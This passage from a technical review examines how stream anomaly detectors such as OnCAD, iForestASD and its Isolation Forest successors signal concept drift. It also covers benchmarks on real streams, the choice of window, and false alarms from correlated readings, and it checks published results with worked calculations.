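| OnCAD | 93% | 2% |
| 2017 method | 86% | 1% |
| Ensemble | 82% | 1% |
| Online k-means, ART-2 | 0% | 0% |

In 1,000 points with 50 anomalies, OnCAD would flag about 46 anomalies and 19 normal points. Its false-alarm rate is about twice what a 99% boundary implies. The small samples behind new clusters and a slight shrinkage of the ellipses probably both contribute.

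### Clusters that OnCAD missed

OnCAD performs less well in a later chapter of the thesis. Chenaghlou tried several values of the DBSCAN radius on each dataset and kept the one with the lowest Xie-Beni index. This index divides the average squared distance between points and their cluster centres by the squared distance between the two closest centres, so compact, well-separated clusters score low. OnCAD still missed many clusters, which Chenaghlou attributes mainly to the radius.

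| Data | Clusters | Missed | NMI of OnCAD | NMI with index monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, clusters arrive in turn | 7 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Artificial, last five arrive together | 7 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gas sensors, two features | 12 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

These results may even overstate OnCAD's performance, because trying several radii takes repeated passes over the data, which a live stream does not allow. Chenaghlou left OnCAD out of a test with 12 gas features on the grounds that its performance deteriorates as the number of features grows. That is hard to reconcile with the NMI of 0.92 in the earlier test, which also used 12 features from these sensors.

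The last column of the table shows a version of OnCAD that monitors the Xie-Beni index and adds or merges clusters when the index jumps. Moshtaghi and colleagues had found that a running index rises suddenly when a new cluster appears and falls again once the algorithm has modelled it. If the index stays high, the algorithm has probably failed to model the new cluster. The index could serve as a second drift signal that does not depend on the radius, but it needs fading memory. In one of their tests, a version that weighted all data equally did not respond to a change after about 1,750 points.

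### Why the ellipse shrinks

Updating a cluster only with points inside its boundary protects it from outliers but also excludes the most extreme normal points. The estimated spread is then too small, which moves the boundary inwards and excludes more points. Whether this process stops depends on where the boundary lies.

Take one feature with a true standard deviation of 1, and let $s$ be the cluster's estimate. The 99% boundary lies at a distance of $c=2.576\,s$ from the mean. In the long run, the estimate settles where it equals the standard deviation of the points inside its own boundary:

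$$s^2=1-\frac{2c\,\phi(c)}{2\Phi(c)-1},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The solution is $s\approx0.95$. The table shows how much the result depends on the boundary.

| Boundary | Long-run standard deviation | Normal points outside |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 0.69 | 18% |
| 90% | shrinks towards 0 | nearly all |

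OnCAD's choice of 99% is thus much safer than the 95% usual in statistical tests. Below about 92%, the shrinkage would never stop. Shrinkage is weaker with more features. With ten features and a 99% boundary, the estimated standard deviations settle at 99% of their true values.

A constant can correct this bias, as in robust fits of a fixed ellipse. With one feature and a 99% boundary, the program would divide each squared deviation by 0.925 before updating the variance.

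### How slow drift escapes detection

Suppose the mean of one feature moves by 0.01 standard deviations with every observation, and a cluster with fading memory follows it at an update rate of $\eta=0.01$. Each update closes 1% of the gap between the cluster's mean and the true mean, while the drift adds 0.01 standard deviations. The gap therefore levels off at one standard deviation, where 1% of it equals the drift per observation and the cluster moves as fast as the data.

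The cluster updates its variance as well as its mean, and the gap between its mean and the data's inflates that variance. Squared deviations from the lagging mean average $1+1^2=2$, so the 99% boundary moves from 2.6 to about 3.6 standard deviations from the cluster's mean. Only about 0.5% of the points then fall outside, fewer than with no drift. If the cluster kept its original variance and updated its mean with every point, about 6% would fall outside. After 1,000 observations the data have moved by ten standard deviations, but only roughly ten points have fallen outside the boundary, so a monitor that counted such points would not detect the drift.

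If OnCAD counts all points equally, its response to drift depends on how many points the cluster already has. A cluster with 10,000 points hardly moves, so after about 250 observations around half of the new points lie outside it, and OnCAD creates a new cluster. A cluster with only 100 points stretches along the path of the drift until its standard deviation is about three times the original, and no more than about 5% of the new points ever fall outside it. OnCAD needs a tenth of the window to form a new cluster, so it would miss the entire drift. A new cluster that splits off from an old one also starts with few points, so it would probably absorb the rest of the drift in the same way, and the user would see one event for a shift of ten standard deviations.

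Whether adapting to drift is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. The *Adaptable and Interpretable Framework for Novelty Detection in Real-Time IoT Systems* (2023) treats it as an advantage, because a monitor for industrial equipment lasts longer if it adjusts to changes that its designers did not foresee. Adapting may be appropriate when a sensor is ageing but not when a bearing is slowly overheating, and the readings alone may not reveal which is happening. The method in *Incremental Gaussian Mixture Clustering for Data Streams* (2024) stores suspected outliers and re-examines them as the clusters evolve. This can correct a label that was assigned too early, but it does not help with slow drift, because hardly any points are flagged as possible outliers.

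An attacker can exploit the same weakness by feeding a detector points just inside its boundary. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov derive bounds on how far such an attack can move the centre of a self-updating detector. They show that the attack succeeds if the attacker is unconstrained, but that suitable constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the data, strictly limit it.

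A simple safeguard against both drift and attack is to keep a copy of the original ellipse and measure how far the updated mean has moved from it. In the example with fading memory, that distance reaches about nine standard deviations after 1,000 observations.

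## iForestASD and drift signals from Isolation Forest scores

Unlike OnCAD, which describes normal data with ellipses, Isolation Forest makes no assumption about the shape of the data, because it scores a point by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the rest. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published the method in 2008 for fixed datasets, and many later methods adapt it to streams. Most of these aim to keep finding anomalies as the data change, rather than to report the change.

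### How Isolation Forest scores a point

The algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a small random subsample of the reference data, typically 256 points.
2. Choose a feature at random, and cut the subsample at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest readings.
3. Cut each part again in the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit, which is eight cuts for 256 points.
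4. Grow many such trees, each from a new subsample.
5. Send the point to be scored down every tree and average the number of cuts on its way. This average is its path length, $E[h(x)]$.

The isolation score is

$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H_{n-1}-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the size of the subsample and $H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$. The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length of the points in a fully grown tree. If a tree stops while $m$ points are still together, the program adds $c(m)$ for the missing cuts. With 256 points, $c(n)$ is about 10.2, so a point with a path length of 5 gets a score of 0.71.

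For a single feature and fully grown trees, the expected path length has an exact formula, which *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) explains geometrically. Each gap between neighbouring readings adds its width divided by the distance from the scored reading to the gap's far end. For the readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the expected path length of 10 is 7/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 = 1.34, and that of 2 is 3.38. Since $c(5)$ is 2.57, their scores are 0.70 and 0.40.

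A score of 0.5 only means that a point's path has average length. If normal readings are spread evenly over a range, the scoring formula implies that about a third of them score above 0.5.

### iForestASD

Ding and Fei adapted the method to streams in 2013 and called the result iForestASD. Togbe, Barry and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for Data Streams Based on Isolation Forest Using Scikit-Multiflow*, describe its steps:

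1. Build a forest from the first complete window.
2. Score the points of the next window and flag those above a cut-off, which Togbe and colleagues set at 0.5.
3. Compute the share of flagged points.
4. If this share exceeds a preset value $u$, conclude that drift has occurred, discard the forest and build a new one from the current window. Otherwise keep the old forest.

The choice of $u$ largely determines how often the algorithm raises a false alarm. If the forest flags 5% of points when there is no drift, and the points are independent, the number flagged in a window follows a binomial distribution. The table shows how many drift-free windows would trigger a rebuild.

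| Points in the window | Rebuilds with $u$ = 5% | Rebuilds with $u$ = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 24% |
| 100 | 38% | 13% |
| 500 | 45% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 0.2% |

If $u$ equals the share of points flagged without drift, nearly half of all drift-free windows trigger a rebuild, and longer windows do not help. Setting $u$ two percentage points above that share works well with windows of 500 points. If drift then raised the flagged share to 10%, about 99% of windows would trigger a rebuild.

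Ding and Fei, and later Togbe and colleagues, set $u$ to the true share of anomalies in each dataset. This share is usually unknown in practice. It is also the wrong quantity, because the rule compares $u$ with the share of points that the forest flags. With evenly spread readings and a cut-off of 0.5, the forest would flag about a third of normal points, so a $u$ of 1% would lead to a rebuild at every window. A user could avoid this by measuring the flagged share on clean windows not used to build the forest and setting $u$ somewhat above it.

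Rebuilding also creates a contamination problem, because iForestASD trains each new forest on a window it selected for having many points that looked abnormal. Isolation Forest tolerated abnormal training records well in the water-treatment test by Ozbek and colleagues, but those records amounted to at most 10% of the normal data. Suppose a faulty sensor repeats one reading far outside the normal range. If a tree's 256 points include a single such reading, one cut usually isolates it and its score is about 0.93. If faulty readings make up a tenth of the window, one cut separates all 26 from the rest, but the program adds $c(26)$ because the identical readings remain together, and the score falls to 0.64. If they make up half of the window, the score is 0.51, and they look about as normal as the other points.

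The same problem affects the first window, which iForestASD has to assume is normal. A fault present from the start that affects half the readings would never stand out.

Not every implementation of iForestASD includes the drift check. PySAD, a Python library for finding anomalies in streams, has a model called IForestASD that omits it, according to a note in its code. The model refits on a schedule, every 2,048 observations by default, so a refit is not evidence of drift.

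### Passing scores or labels to a change detector

Togbe, Chabchoub and colleagues (2021), in *Anomalies Detection Using Isolation in Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, write that iForestASD "does not have a real drift detection method", because it depends on a rate that users do not know. They replaced the comparison with $u$ in three ways. Two versions use ADWIN, described earlier, which looks for a split between older and newer values with different averages. One passes it the isolation scores, and the other passes it the labels (1 for a flagged point, 0 otherwise). The third version, NDKSWIN, applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples of one variable, to the features themselves instead of the forest's output. It signals drift if at least one feature has changed.

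ADWIN estimates the usual share of flagged points from the stream, so the user doesn't have to supply it, but it needs more data to react. Under its standard formula, with a common confidence parameter of 0.002, it would need roughly 600 points to detect a rise in that share from 5% to 10% after a long stable period.

The table shows how often each version rebuilt its forest, followed by its F1 for finding anomalies. Shuttle and SMTP are real datasets, and SEA is an artificial stream of 10,000 points.

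| Stream and window size | iForestASD | ADWIN on scores | ADWIN on labels | NDKSWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, 100 | 0, 0.72 | 0, 0.74 | 0, 0.73 | 3, 0.70 |
| SMTP, 100 | 88, 0.37 | 6, 0.33 | 10, 0.33 | 11, 0.34 |
| SEA, 100 | 99, 0.41 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.42 | 7, 0.41 |
| SEA, 500 | 19, 0.39 | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.39 | 2, 0.38 |

On SEA, iForestASD rebuilt its forest 99 times, once for every window after the first, which was needed for training (10,000 points make 100 windows of 100). Togbe, Chabchoub and colleagues set the threshold $u$ to the listed anomaly rate of 0.1%, so a single flagged point, which is 1% of a window, was enough to trigger a rebuild. Because the detector signalled drift in every window it tested, its signals could not show when a change occurred.

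The features may also not have drifted at all. In the standard SEA generator, drift changes only the rule that assigns the labels, while the three features keep the same distribution. If the study used it in this form, all 99 rebuilds were false alarms, and the two ADWIN versions correctly triggered none.

The opposite happened on Shuttle, where $u$ was 7.15%, again the true anomaly rate, and no window exceeded it. If the forest had flagged exactly the anomalies and these had been scattered at random, about 42% of windows would have exceeded $u$. The forest must have flagged fewer points than there were anomalies. In both cases the number of rebuilds depended mainly on how the flagged share compared with $u$, so it is weak evidence about drift.

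The F1 values on SEA are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. An anomaly rate of 0.1% means ten anomalies in 10,000 points. Each of the 99 rebuilds required at least one flagged point, so the forest flagged at least 99 points. Even if these included all ten anomalies, F1 could not exceed 0.18, but the reported value is 0.41. Either the stream held many more anomalies than listed, in which case $u$ was far too low, or the figure is not the usual F1 for anomalies.

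It is unclear what F1 measures here, but it was nearly the same with 99 rebuilds as with none. The new versions avoided many unnecessary rebuilds without losing accuracy, but this does not show that they detect drift. The three versions rebuilt the model between 6 and 11 times on SMTP, and we can't tell which count is closest to the true number of changes because the times of change are unknown.

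### Replacing individual trees

Discarding the whole forest also throws away trees that may still be useful. PCB-iForest keeps a performance counter for each tree, which goes up when the tree classifies a point the same way as the whole forest and down when it doesn't. When NDKSWIN signals drift, the algorithm replaces only the trees with low counters. This saves work, but agreement with the majority is a doubtful measure of a tree's usefulness after an abrupt change, because outdated trees get higher counters if most of the forest is out of date.

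*A Fast and Accurate Tree-based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Streaming Data* (Moeenfar, Kiani and colleagues, 2025) introduced EiForestASD, which uses the same drift signal as iForestASD. If the share of a window's points flagged as anomalies exceeds $u$, EiForestASD scores the window again with each tree separately and replaces every tree that flags a share greater than $u$. On eight datasets, it needed 15% to 19% less computing time than iForestASD, depending on the window size. With windows of 500 points, its average F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.51 for iForestASD.

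It is unclear why this works. The path length in a single tree is largely random and becomes informative only when averaged over many trees. In any one tree, a large share of normal points have shorter paths than average and so score above 0.5. The experiments used values of $u$ from 0.03% to 10%, so nearly every tree should fail such a test, which would make EiForestASD almost the same as iForestASD. Moeenfar and colleagues also describe the trees to be removed as those that label *most* of the window as anomalies, a much more lenient standard than the one in their algorithm. They do not report how many trees were kept in a typical update, which would show whether nearly all of them fail.

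Moeenfar and colleagues also say that a score of 0.5 corresponds to half the expected depth. By the formula, a score of 0.5 corresponds to the full expected depth, and half that depth gives a score of 0.71. A cut-off of 0.71 would flag far fewer normal points than a cut-off of 0.5. They do acknowledge that the true anomaly rate, which they used for $u$, is usually unknown.

*ADDAEIL* (2025) separates two decisions that EiForestASD makes with one number. It decides how many trees to replace by comparing the raw data of successive windows, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the Mann-Whitney test, which responds mainly to a shift in level. It decides which trees to replace by measuring how much each tree's distribution of path lengths has changed. ADDAEIL uses this change only to rank the trees, but it could also serve as a drift signal. It would be more informative than a count of flagged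 points because it uses the whole distribution.

Old trees can become useful again if earlier conditions return. Moeenfar and colleagues' Historical Isolated Forest stores past forests along with the mean and standard deviation of their training data. After drift, it reuses the forest whose training data are most similar to the current window. Reusing a forest was faster than building a new one, but it often did not improve anomaly detection and sometimes made it worse.

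### Online-iForest and the difference between adapting and signalling

The survey *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) describes the usual design for streams as an anomaly detector with a separate drift detector that decides when to update it. Online-iForest, which Leveni, Cassales and colleagues (2024) present in *Online Isolation Forest*, has no drift detector and updates every tree with every observation.

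Each tree divides the data space into bins and counts the points in them. A buffer holds the latest $\omega$ observations. The tree increases the counts along a point's path when the point enters the buffer and decreases them when it leaves. A bin at depth $k$ splits in two once it holds $\eta\,2^k$ points, where $\eta$ is a setting. If the count later falls below this number, the tree merges the two halves. The tree does not keep a separate list of the points in each bin, so after a split it estimates the count in each half by scattering artificial points evenly over the bin.

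The score has the same form as before, with a different normalisation:

$$s(x)=2^{-E[D(x)]/\log_2(\omega/\eta)},\qquad D(x)=k+\log_2\frac{h}{\eta},$$

where $h$ is the number of points in the bin that contains $x$. With 2,048 observations in the buffer and $\eta=32$, the divisor is 6. A point in a bin at depth 4 with 128 points has $D=6$ and a score of 0.50. A point in a bin at depth 1 with 32 points has $D=1$ and a score of 0.89.

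Leveni and colleagues found that Online-iForest was about as accurate as other online methods and faster than all of them. *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (2025) uses it on industrial data. A shorter buffer makes Online-iForest adapt faster but model the data in less detail.

Online-iForest does not signal drift. Once data from new conditions have filled the buffer, the forest models only those conditions. Leveni and colleagues also assume that anomalies are few and do not form dense, populous clusters. Novel-region drift produces such a cluster if it lasts, so by design the method soon treats it as normal. An operator could try to detect drift by counting splits and merges, which should become more frequent when the data move, but this would need its own threshold and tests. The method in *Bilateral-Weighted Online Adaptive Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection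 in Streaming Data* (2022) also adapts without a drift alarm, by removing old trees and creating new ones.

| Method | What leads to an update | Drift signal |
|---|---|---|
| iForestASD | flagged share of a window above $u$ | from thresholded scores |
| ADWIN versions | change in the average score or flagged share | from scores or labels |
| NDKSWIN version, PCB-iForest | change in at least one feature | from the features |
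| EiForestASD | flagged share of a window above $u$ | from thresholded scores |
| ADDAEIL | change between successive windows of data | from the data |
| Online-iForest | every observation | none |

Only three of the six methods in the table use isolation scores to signal drift. The other three use the forest to find anomalies, and either monitor the distribution by another means or don't monitor it at all.

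### Scores outside the reference range

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point keeps growing as the point moves away from the reference data, but its isolation score does not. Every cut lies within the range of the training data, so a reading above that range falls above every cut and follows the same path as the highest training reading, no matter how high it is.

For 256 evenly spread readings of one feature, that path has an expected length of 6.1, which gives a score of 0.66. If the reference readings lie between 0 and 1, new readings of 1.1 and 1,000 both get this score. The score can therefore show that readings have left the range, but not how far or whether they are still moving.

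When only one feature drifts, having more features weakens the signal, because most cuts then use features that have not changed. In a rough calculation with ten independent, evenly spread features, a point outside the range of one feature scores about 0.52 on average, against 0.50 for normal points. A cut-off of 0.6 would miss most such points, however far outside the range they were. The average score over a long window might still reveal the change. If all ten features leave their ranges together, the score is again about 0.66.

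The faulty sensor in the earlier example scored 0.93 because its reading was among the training points. The range of possible cuts therefore extended out to it, and a single cut could isolate it. A new point cannot extend the range until a tree has been trained on it, so drift is harder to detect than an anomaly already in a fixed dataset.

### Cuts parallel to the axes

Each cut in a standard tree uses a single feature, so it runs parallel to the axes. This distorts the scores, as Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) show in *Extended Isolation Forest*. They generated two clusters around (0, 10) and (10, 0) and coloured the plane by isolation score. Bands of low scores extended from each cluster along both axes. Where the bands crossed, near (0, 0) and (10, 10), they formed "ghost" clusters, where scores looked fairly normal although there were no data nearby.

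A point at (0, 0) gets a lower anomaly score because its first value is typical of one cluster and its second value is typical of the other. After a cut separates the clusters, the point is on the same side as one of them, and half of the remaining cuts use a feature in which its value is typical of that cluster. In a rough calculation with evenly filled square clusters and 256 points, it scores about 0.6. A point far outside both clusters in both features scores only 0.65, because scores stop rising there.

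If the whole stream moves from the two real clusters to the two ghosts, the average score rises from about 0.5 to 0.6. ADWIN would probably detect this change, but iForestASD with a cut-off of 0.65 might not. NDKSWIN would not detect the drift, because half the values of each feature are still around 0 and half around 10, and only the relation between the features has changed. PCB-iForest relies on NDKSWIN, so it would keep all its old trees.

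Hariri and colleagues' Extended Isolation Forest cuts the data at random angles. At each step, it draws a random direction and a random point within the range of the current data, then cuts through that point at a right angle to the direction. This removed the bands and ghosts, and took about as long to compute as the standard Isolation Forest. They also describe rotating the data by a random angle before growing each tree, but consider this less satisfactory. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) likewise finds slanted cuts better suited to complex dependencies between features.

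Slanted cuts make the scores depend on the units of the features. A slanted cut adds features together, so a feature in millimetres counts a thousand times as much as it would in metres, and users have to put all features on a common scale first. Ordinary trees give the same scores in any units because they cut each feature within its own range. Scores still level off with slanted cuts, because a point that moves ever farther in one direction eventually stays on the same side of every cut.

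### Drift that leaves the scores unchanged

Suppose a machine spends half its time in each of two modes. One sensor reads around 0 in the first mode and around 10 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Readings from the two modes are equally easy for the forest to isolate, so they have the same distribution of scores.

If the machine gets stuck in the first mode, half of the normal behaviour disappears. The average reading falls from 5 to 0. For a window of 100 independent readings, that is almost ten standard errors, so a simple test of the mean would detect it. But the distribution of isolation scores stays the same, so neither iForestASD nor ADWIN can detect the change from the scores or labels, whatever the threshold. Extended Isolation Forest has the same problem. NDKSWIN tests the readings directly and would detect the change easily.

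Re-weighting drift can leave the distribution of scores unchanged even when the data has no separate clusters. If readings were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and now fall evenly between 0.5 and 1, the scores keep about the same distribution, because a forest trained on the original readings gives about the same score to readings equally far from 0.5.

Other changes make the scores fall. When readings that used to vary widely settle near the centre of their old range, their paths become longer and the forest flags fewer of them. iForestASD would miss this change because it signals drift only when the flagged share is too high. ADWIN applied to the scores could detect it because it responds to both increases and decreases.

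### Comparing scores from different forests

Rebuilding the forest removes the stable reference that a drift signal needs. The score is relative to the average path length, so points from the window that trained the forest typically score about 0.5, whatever that window contains. If the program rebuilds the forest between January and June, the average score can be 0.5 in both months even if the data has changed completely.

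Two forests can also score the same point differently when the data distribution has not changed. A forest trained on 50 or 100 points depends heavily on which points were in the window, especially those with the highest and lowest values, which set the range of the cuts. If a program passes scores from the old and new forests to ADWIN as a single series, ADWIN may report the switch between forests as drift. The program should restart ADWIN after each rebuild, or use the same forest to score the data from before and after it.

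Both problems could be solved by keeping the first forest to detect drift and updating a second one to detect anomalies. The first forest could show how far the stream has moved since the start, at least until the readings leave that forest's range. Whether an updated forest finds anomalies better than a fixed one depends on the stream.

### How much evidence there is

Considerable evidence shows that updated forests can find anomalies in streams, but very little shows that isolation scores detect drift well. The studies of iForestASD and its successors report F1, computing time and memory use. Togbe, Chabchoub and colleagues also count rebuilds, but do not compare them with known times of change. Testing drift detection would require streams with known changes and measurements of the false-alarm rate per window, the share of changes detected and the detection delay.

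Isolation Forest did comparatively poorly in the most direct test, the one by Hinder and colleagues described at the start. Part of the reason may be that each of its cuts uses only one feature, while much of the drift in that test changed only the relation between features. Hinder and colleagues also do not seem to have averaged the scores over windows. The ADWIN version that monitors scores does average them, which makes it the most promising of these signals, but its published results do not include a detection rate for a single known drift.

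## Tests on real streams: dependence over time and the choice of window

In real streams, unlike most of the test data described so far, neighbouring readings resemble each other, values follow daily and yearly cycles, and usually nobody knows when the distribution changed. Three recent benchmarks used real streams, but they included few of the detectors covered here, and only one measured drift detection directly.

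### SPLL and an outlier counter on real streams

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested seven detectors that need no labels, including SPLL and OCDD, on 11 real streams. Much like iForestASD, OCDD fits an outlier detector to a fixed reference window and raises an alarm when the share of outliers among recent observations exceeds a limit. Its outlier detector was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data. The benchmark did not include Isolation Forest.

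Only one of the 11 streams has usable times of change: the insect stream with five abrupt changes of temperature. For this stream, the researchers computed the mean time ratio,

$$\mathrm{MTR}=\frac{\mathrm{MTFA}}{\mathrm{MTD}}\,(1-\mathrm{MDR}),$$

where MTFA is the average number of observations between false alarms, MTD the average delay before a detection, and MDR the share of changes missed. The table shows the best result for five of the detectors.

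| Detector | Observations between false alarms | Delay | Changes missed | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | 2,328 | 220 | 0% | 10.6 |
| OCDD | 3,348 | 340 | 20% | 7.9 |

D3, which trains a classifier to tell recent data from older data, had the highest ratio even though it missed three of the five changes. BNDM, which tests each feature separately, found all five. SPLL found four, but its false alarm rate implies about ten false alarms over the 52,848 observations. These figures are optimistic because each comes from the best of many settings, selected using knowledge of the true changes.

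SPLL raised no alarm in 55 of 800 runs, nearly all of them with long windows on an insect stream whose temperature changed slowly. This is probably because the reference window in this version of SPLL moves along directly behind the recent one, so the two differ little when drift is slow, and because the chi-square limit is much too high for long windows, as calculated earlier.

OCDD raised alarms at fixed intervals in 38% of its runs, and the researchers discarded those runs. Many of them used limits of 20% or 30%, as OCDD's designers recommend. But the support vector machine's settings allowed it to treat up to half of the training data as outliers. If it flagged nearly half of the normal readings, almost every window would exceed the limit without any drift. Setting $u$ too low in iForestASD has the same effect.

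### Why better accuracy does not prove that drift was found

On the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that started afresh after each alarm. This measure barely distinguished the seven detectors on the insect stream, where their best accuracies all lay between 65.4% and 66.6%, although their best mean time ratios ranged from 4.7 to 104.6. On most streams, accuracy rose with the number of alarms up to a point, whether or not the alarms were correct.

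Gower-Winter and colleagues explain that retraining after an alarm can improve accuracy even if the alarm was false, because the classifier learns from recent data and, in most streams, the next observations resemble the most recent ones. Higher accuracy therefore does not show that the detector found drift.

They tested this on 11 real streams with between 1,600 and 581,012 observations. The detectors were ADWIN, D3, IBDD and DDM, which monitors a classifier's errors. None of them belongs to the families covered here. As a control, they restarted the classifier on a fixed schedule, every 60 observations on most streams. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier, the schedule gave higher accuracy than ADWIN on eight of the 11 streams. On electricity data, accuracy was 76.3% without restarts, 82.3% with ADWIN and 86.3% with the schedule. On forest data, repeating the previous label was right 91.4%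 of the time, more often than any trained classifier.

On the insect stream with abrupt changes, however, the schedule reached 54.2% and ADWIN reached 63.2%. The timing of restarts may have mattered there, but 60 observations are also very few for learning six classes from 33 features. A random forest retrained every 500 observations on recent data reached 69.8% without any drift detector.

This criticism applies to the studies of iForestASD and its successors, which evaluated drift handling by how well the rebuilt forest found anomalies. It does not apply to experiments such as Asadi's or DriftLens's, in which the researchers inserted the drift and checked which windows the detector flagged.

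### Where the window is cut

The Window Dilemma concerns what a detector can observe. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' example, a Gaussian feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. To compare the start with the end, a detector has to cut the data in between into an old part and a new part. The table shows approximate values for three cuts.

| Cut after step | Old part: mean, standard deviation | New part: mean, standard deviation |
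|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5, 1.0 | 5.5, 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.5, 1.8 | 7.5, 1.8 |
| 90 | 4.5, 2.8 | 9.5, 1.0 |

The means of the two parts differ by 5, half of the true change, wherever the cut is, but their spreads depend on the cut. With an early cut, the first part represents the start well but the second represents the end badly, and a late cut has the opposite effect. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that an alarm shows a difference between two chosen samples, which may not reflect how the source is changing.

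A detector with fixed reference data avoids much of this problem because the reference data and the current window need not be adjacent. If the reference is the first ten steps and the window is the last ten, their means are 0.5 and 9.5, close to the true values. Drift is then clearly defined as a departure from the reference period.

However, someone still has to choose that period. If the reference is the first 50 steps, it includes some of the drift, which raises its standard deviation to 1.8. The last ten steps then lie 4 standard deviations from its mean instead of almost 9. The length of the recent window also matters, since a short window is noisy and a long one mixes different conditions. Lukats and colleagues found no guidance in the publications they reviewed on choosing a length that represents stable conditions.

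### Fixed models against updated ones

Fixed reference data go out of date, so models that keep learning might do better on long streams. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 anomaly detectors fitted once, to the start of each series, with ten that kept updating. The fixed group included Isolation Forest and the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). The updating group included other tree-based methods, but not iForestASD, Online-iForest or OnCAD. The data were 200 real series from 17 datasets, with 20 of the series used only for tuning.

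The study scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the method ranks the labelled anomalies above normal points. It therefore tested how well the methods find anomalies, not whether they signal drift. On average, the fixed models scored 64% higher than the updating ones, and 47% higher with half the training data.

This only weakly supports keeping a Gaussian or an Isolation Forest fixed, because most of the best fixed models were neural networks that analyse sequences of readings, while most of the updating methods judge single points. On series with only single-point anomalies, the four best fixed models and the four best updating methods did not differ significantly. Isolation Forest did worse when fitted only to the start of a series than when fitted to all of it, whereas the MCD's results hardly changed. Parrino and colleagues attribute Isolation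 Forest's worse results to the reference becoming obsolete.

They also examined 75 series with strong drift. On these, most of the updating methods lost less accuracy than most of the fixed ones, but the best fixed models still scored highest. To find these series, they cut each series into batches as long as its training segment and compared the distributions of the batches. A cycle longer than the training segment therefore counts as drift, and they list seasonal variation as a type of drift. The Window Dilemma applies here too, because some of these series might have shown no drift with longer batches.

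### How correlated readings cause false alarms

Suppose a sensor's readings are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between two readings is 0.9 if they are neighbours and falls geometrically as the time between them grows. A detector averages the squared distances in each window and raises an alarm if the average is unusually high or low.

For Gaussian readings, the correlation between two squared distances is the square of the correlation between the readings themselves, so here it is 0.81 for neighbours. In a long window, this multiplies the variance of the average by

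$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.81^k=\frac{1+0.81}{1-0.81}\approx 9.5.$$

The standard deviation is therefore 3.1 times what the formula for independent readings gives. A two-sided test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% places its limits 2.58 assumed standard deviations from the expected value. This is only 0.83 true standard deviations, so about 40% of drift-free windows fall outside the limits.

The table gives the false-alarm rate per window for other correlations, with a nominal rate of 1%. Correlation affects the test on the window's mean more, because the readings are more strongly correlated than their squares.

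| Correlation between neighbours | Test on average squared distance | Test on the window's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 55% |

Longer windows do not help, because the true and the assumed standard deviation shrink at the same rate. Correlation also affects the reference data, where 1,000 readings with a correlation of 0.9 determine the mean only about as precisely as 53 independent ones.

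Artificial test streams rarely reveal this problem. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators for correlation over time. It found no such correlation in two of them, including SEA, and found it in only some features of the third. In the real datasets from the same study, every feature was correlated over time.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows how large the effect can be for detectors that monitor a classifier's errors. With thresholds set on shuffled data, the false-alarm rate per run was between 68% and 99% on two real streams in their original order. Correcting the test statistics for correlation removed only part of the excess false alarms. The rest came from real changes in the inputs that the detectors were not meant to find. Setting the thresholds on data in their original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors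 then missed nearly all the inserted drift.

### Resampling in blocks

A threshold from resampled data is valid only if the resampling preserves the stream's correlation over time. The permutation test for SPLL shuffles single points, and DriftLens sets its thresholds on randomly drawn windows, so both would make the thresholds too tight for a correlated stream. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) discusses circular block permutation, which instead rearranges whole blocks of consecutive observations.

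The blocks have to be much longer than the correlation lasts. A correlation of 0.9 takes 29 steps to fall below 0.05, so blocks of 100 might be enough. But the 4,096 reference points used in the QuantTree experiments would yield only about 40 such blocks. A user with a fixed reference model could instead score real windows of consecutive normal readings that were not used in the fit. This also needs a lot of data, because only one normal window in a hundred exceeds a 1% threshold, and 10,000 readings contain only 100 separate windows of 100.

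A correct threshold also makes the detector less sensitive. In the example, the detector needs about 9.5 times as many readings per window to detect the same change in the average squared distance as it would with independent readings.

### Modelling the residuals

Another remedy is to monitor prediction errors, or residuals, as Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos do. In the example, the best prediction is 0.9 times the previous reading, and the residuals are independent with a standard deviation of 0.44.

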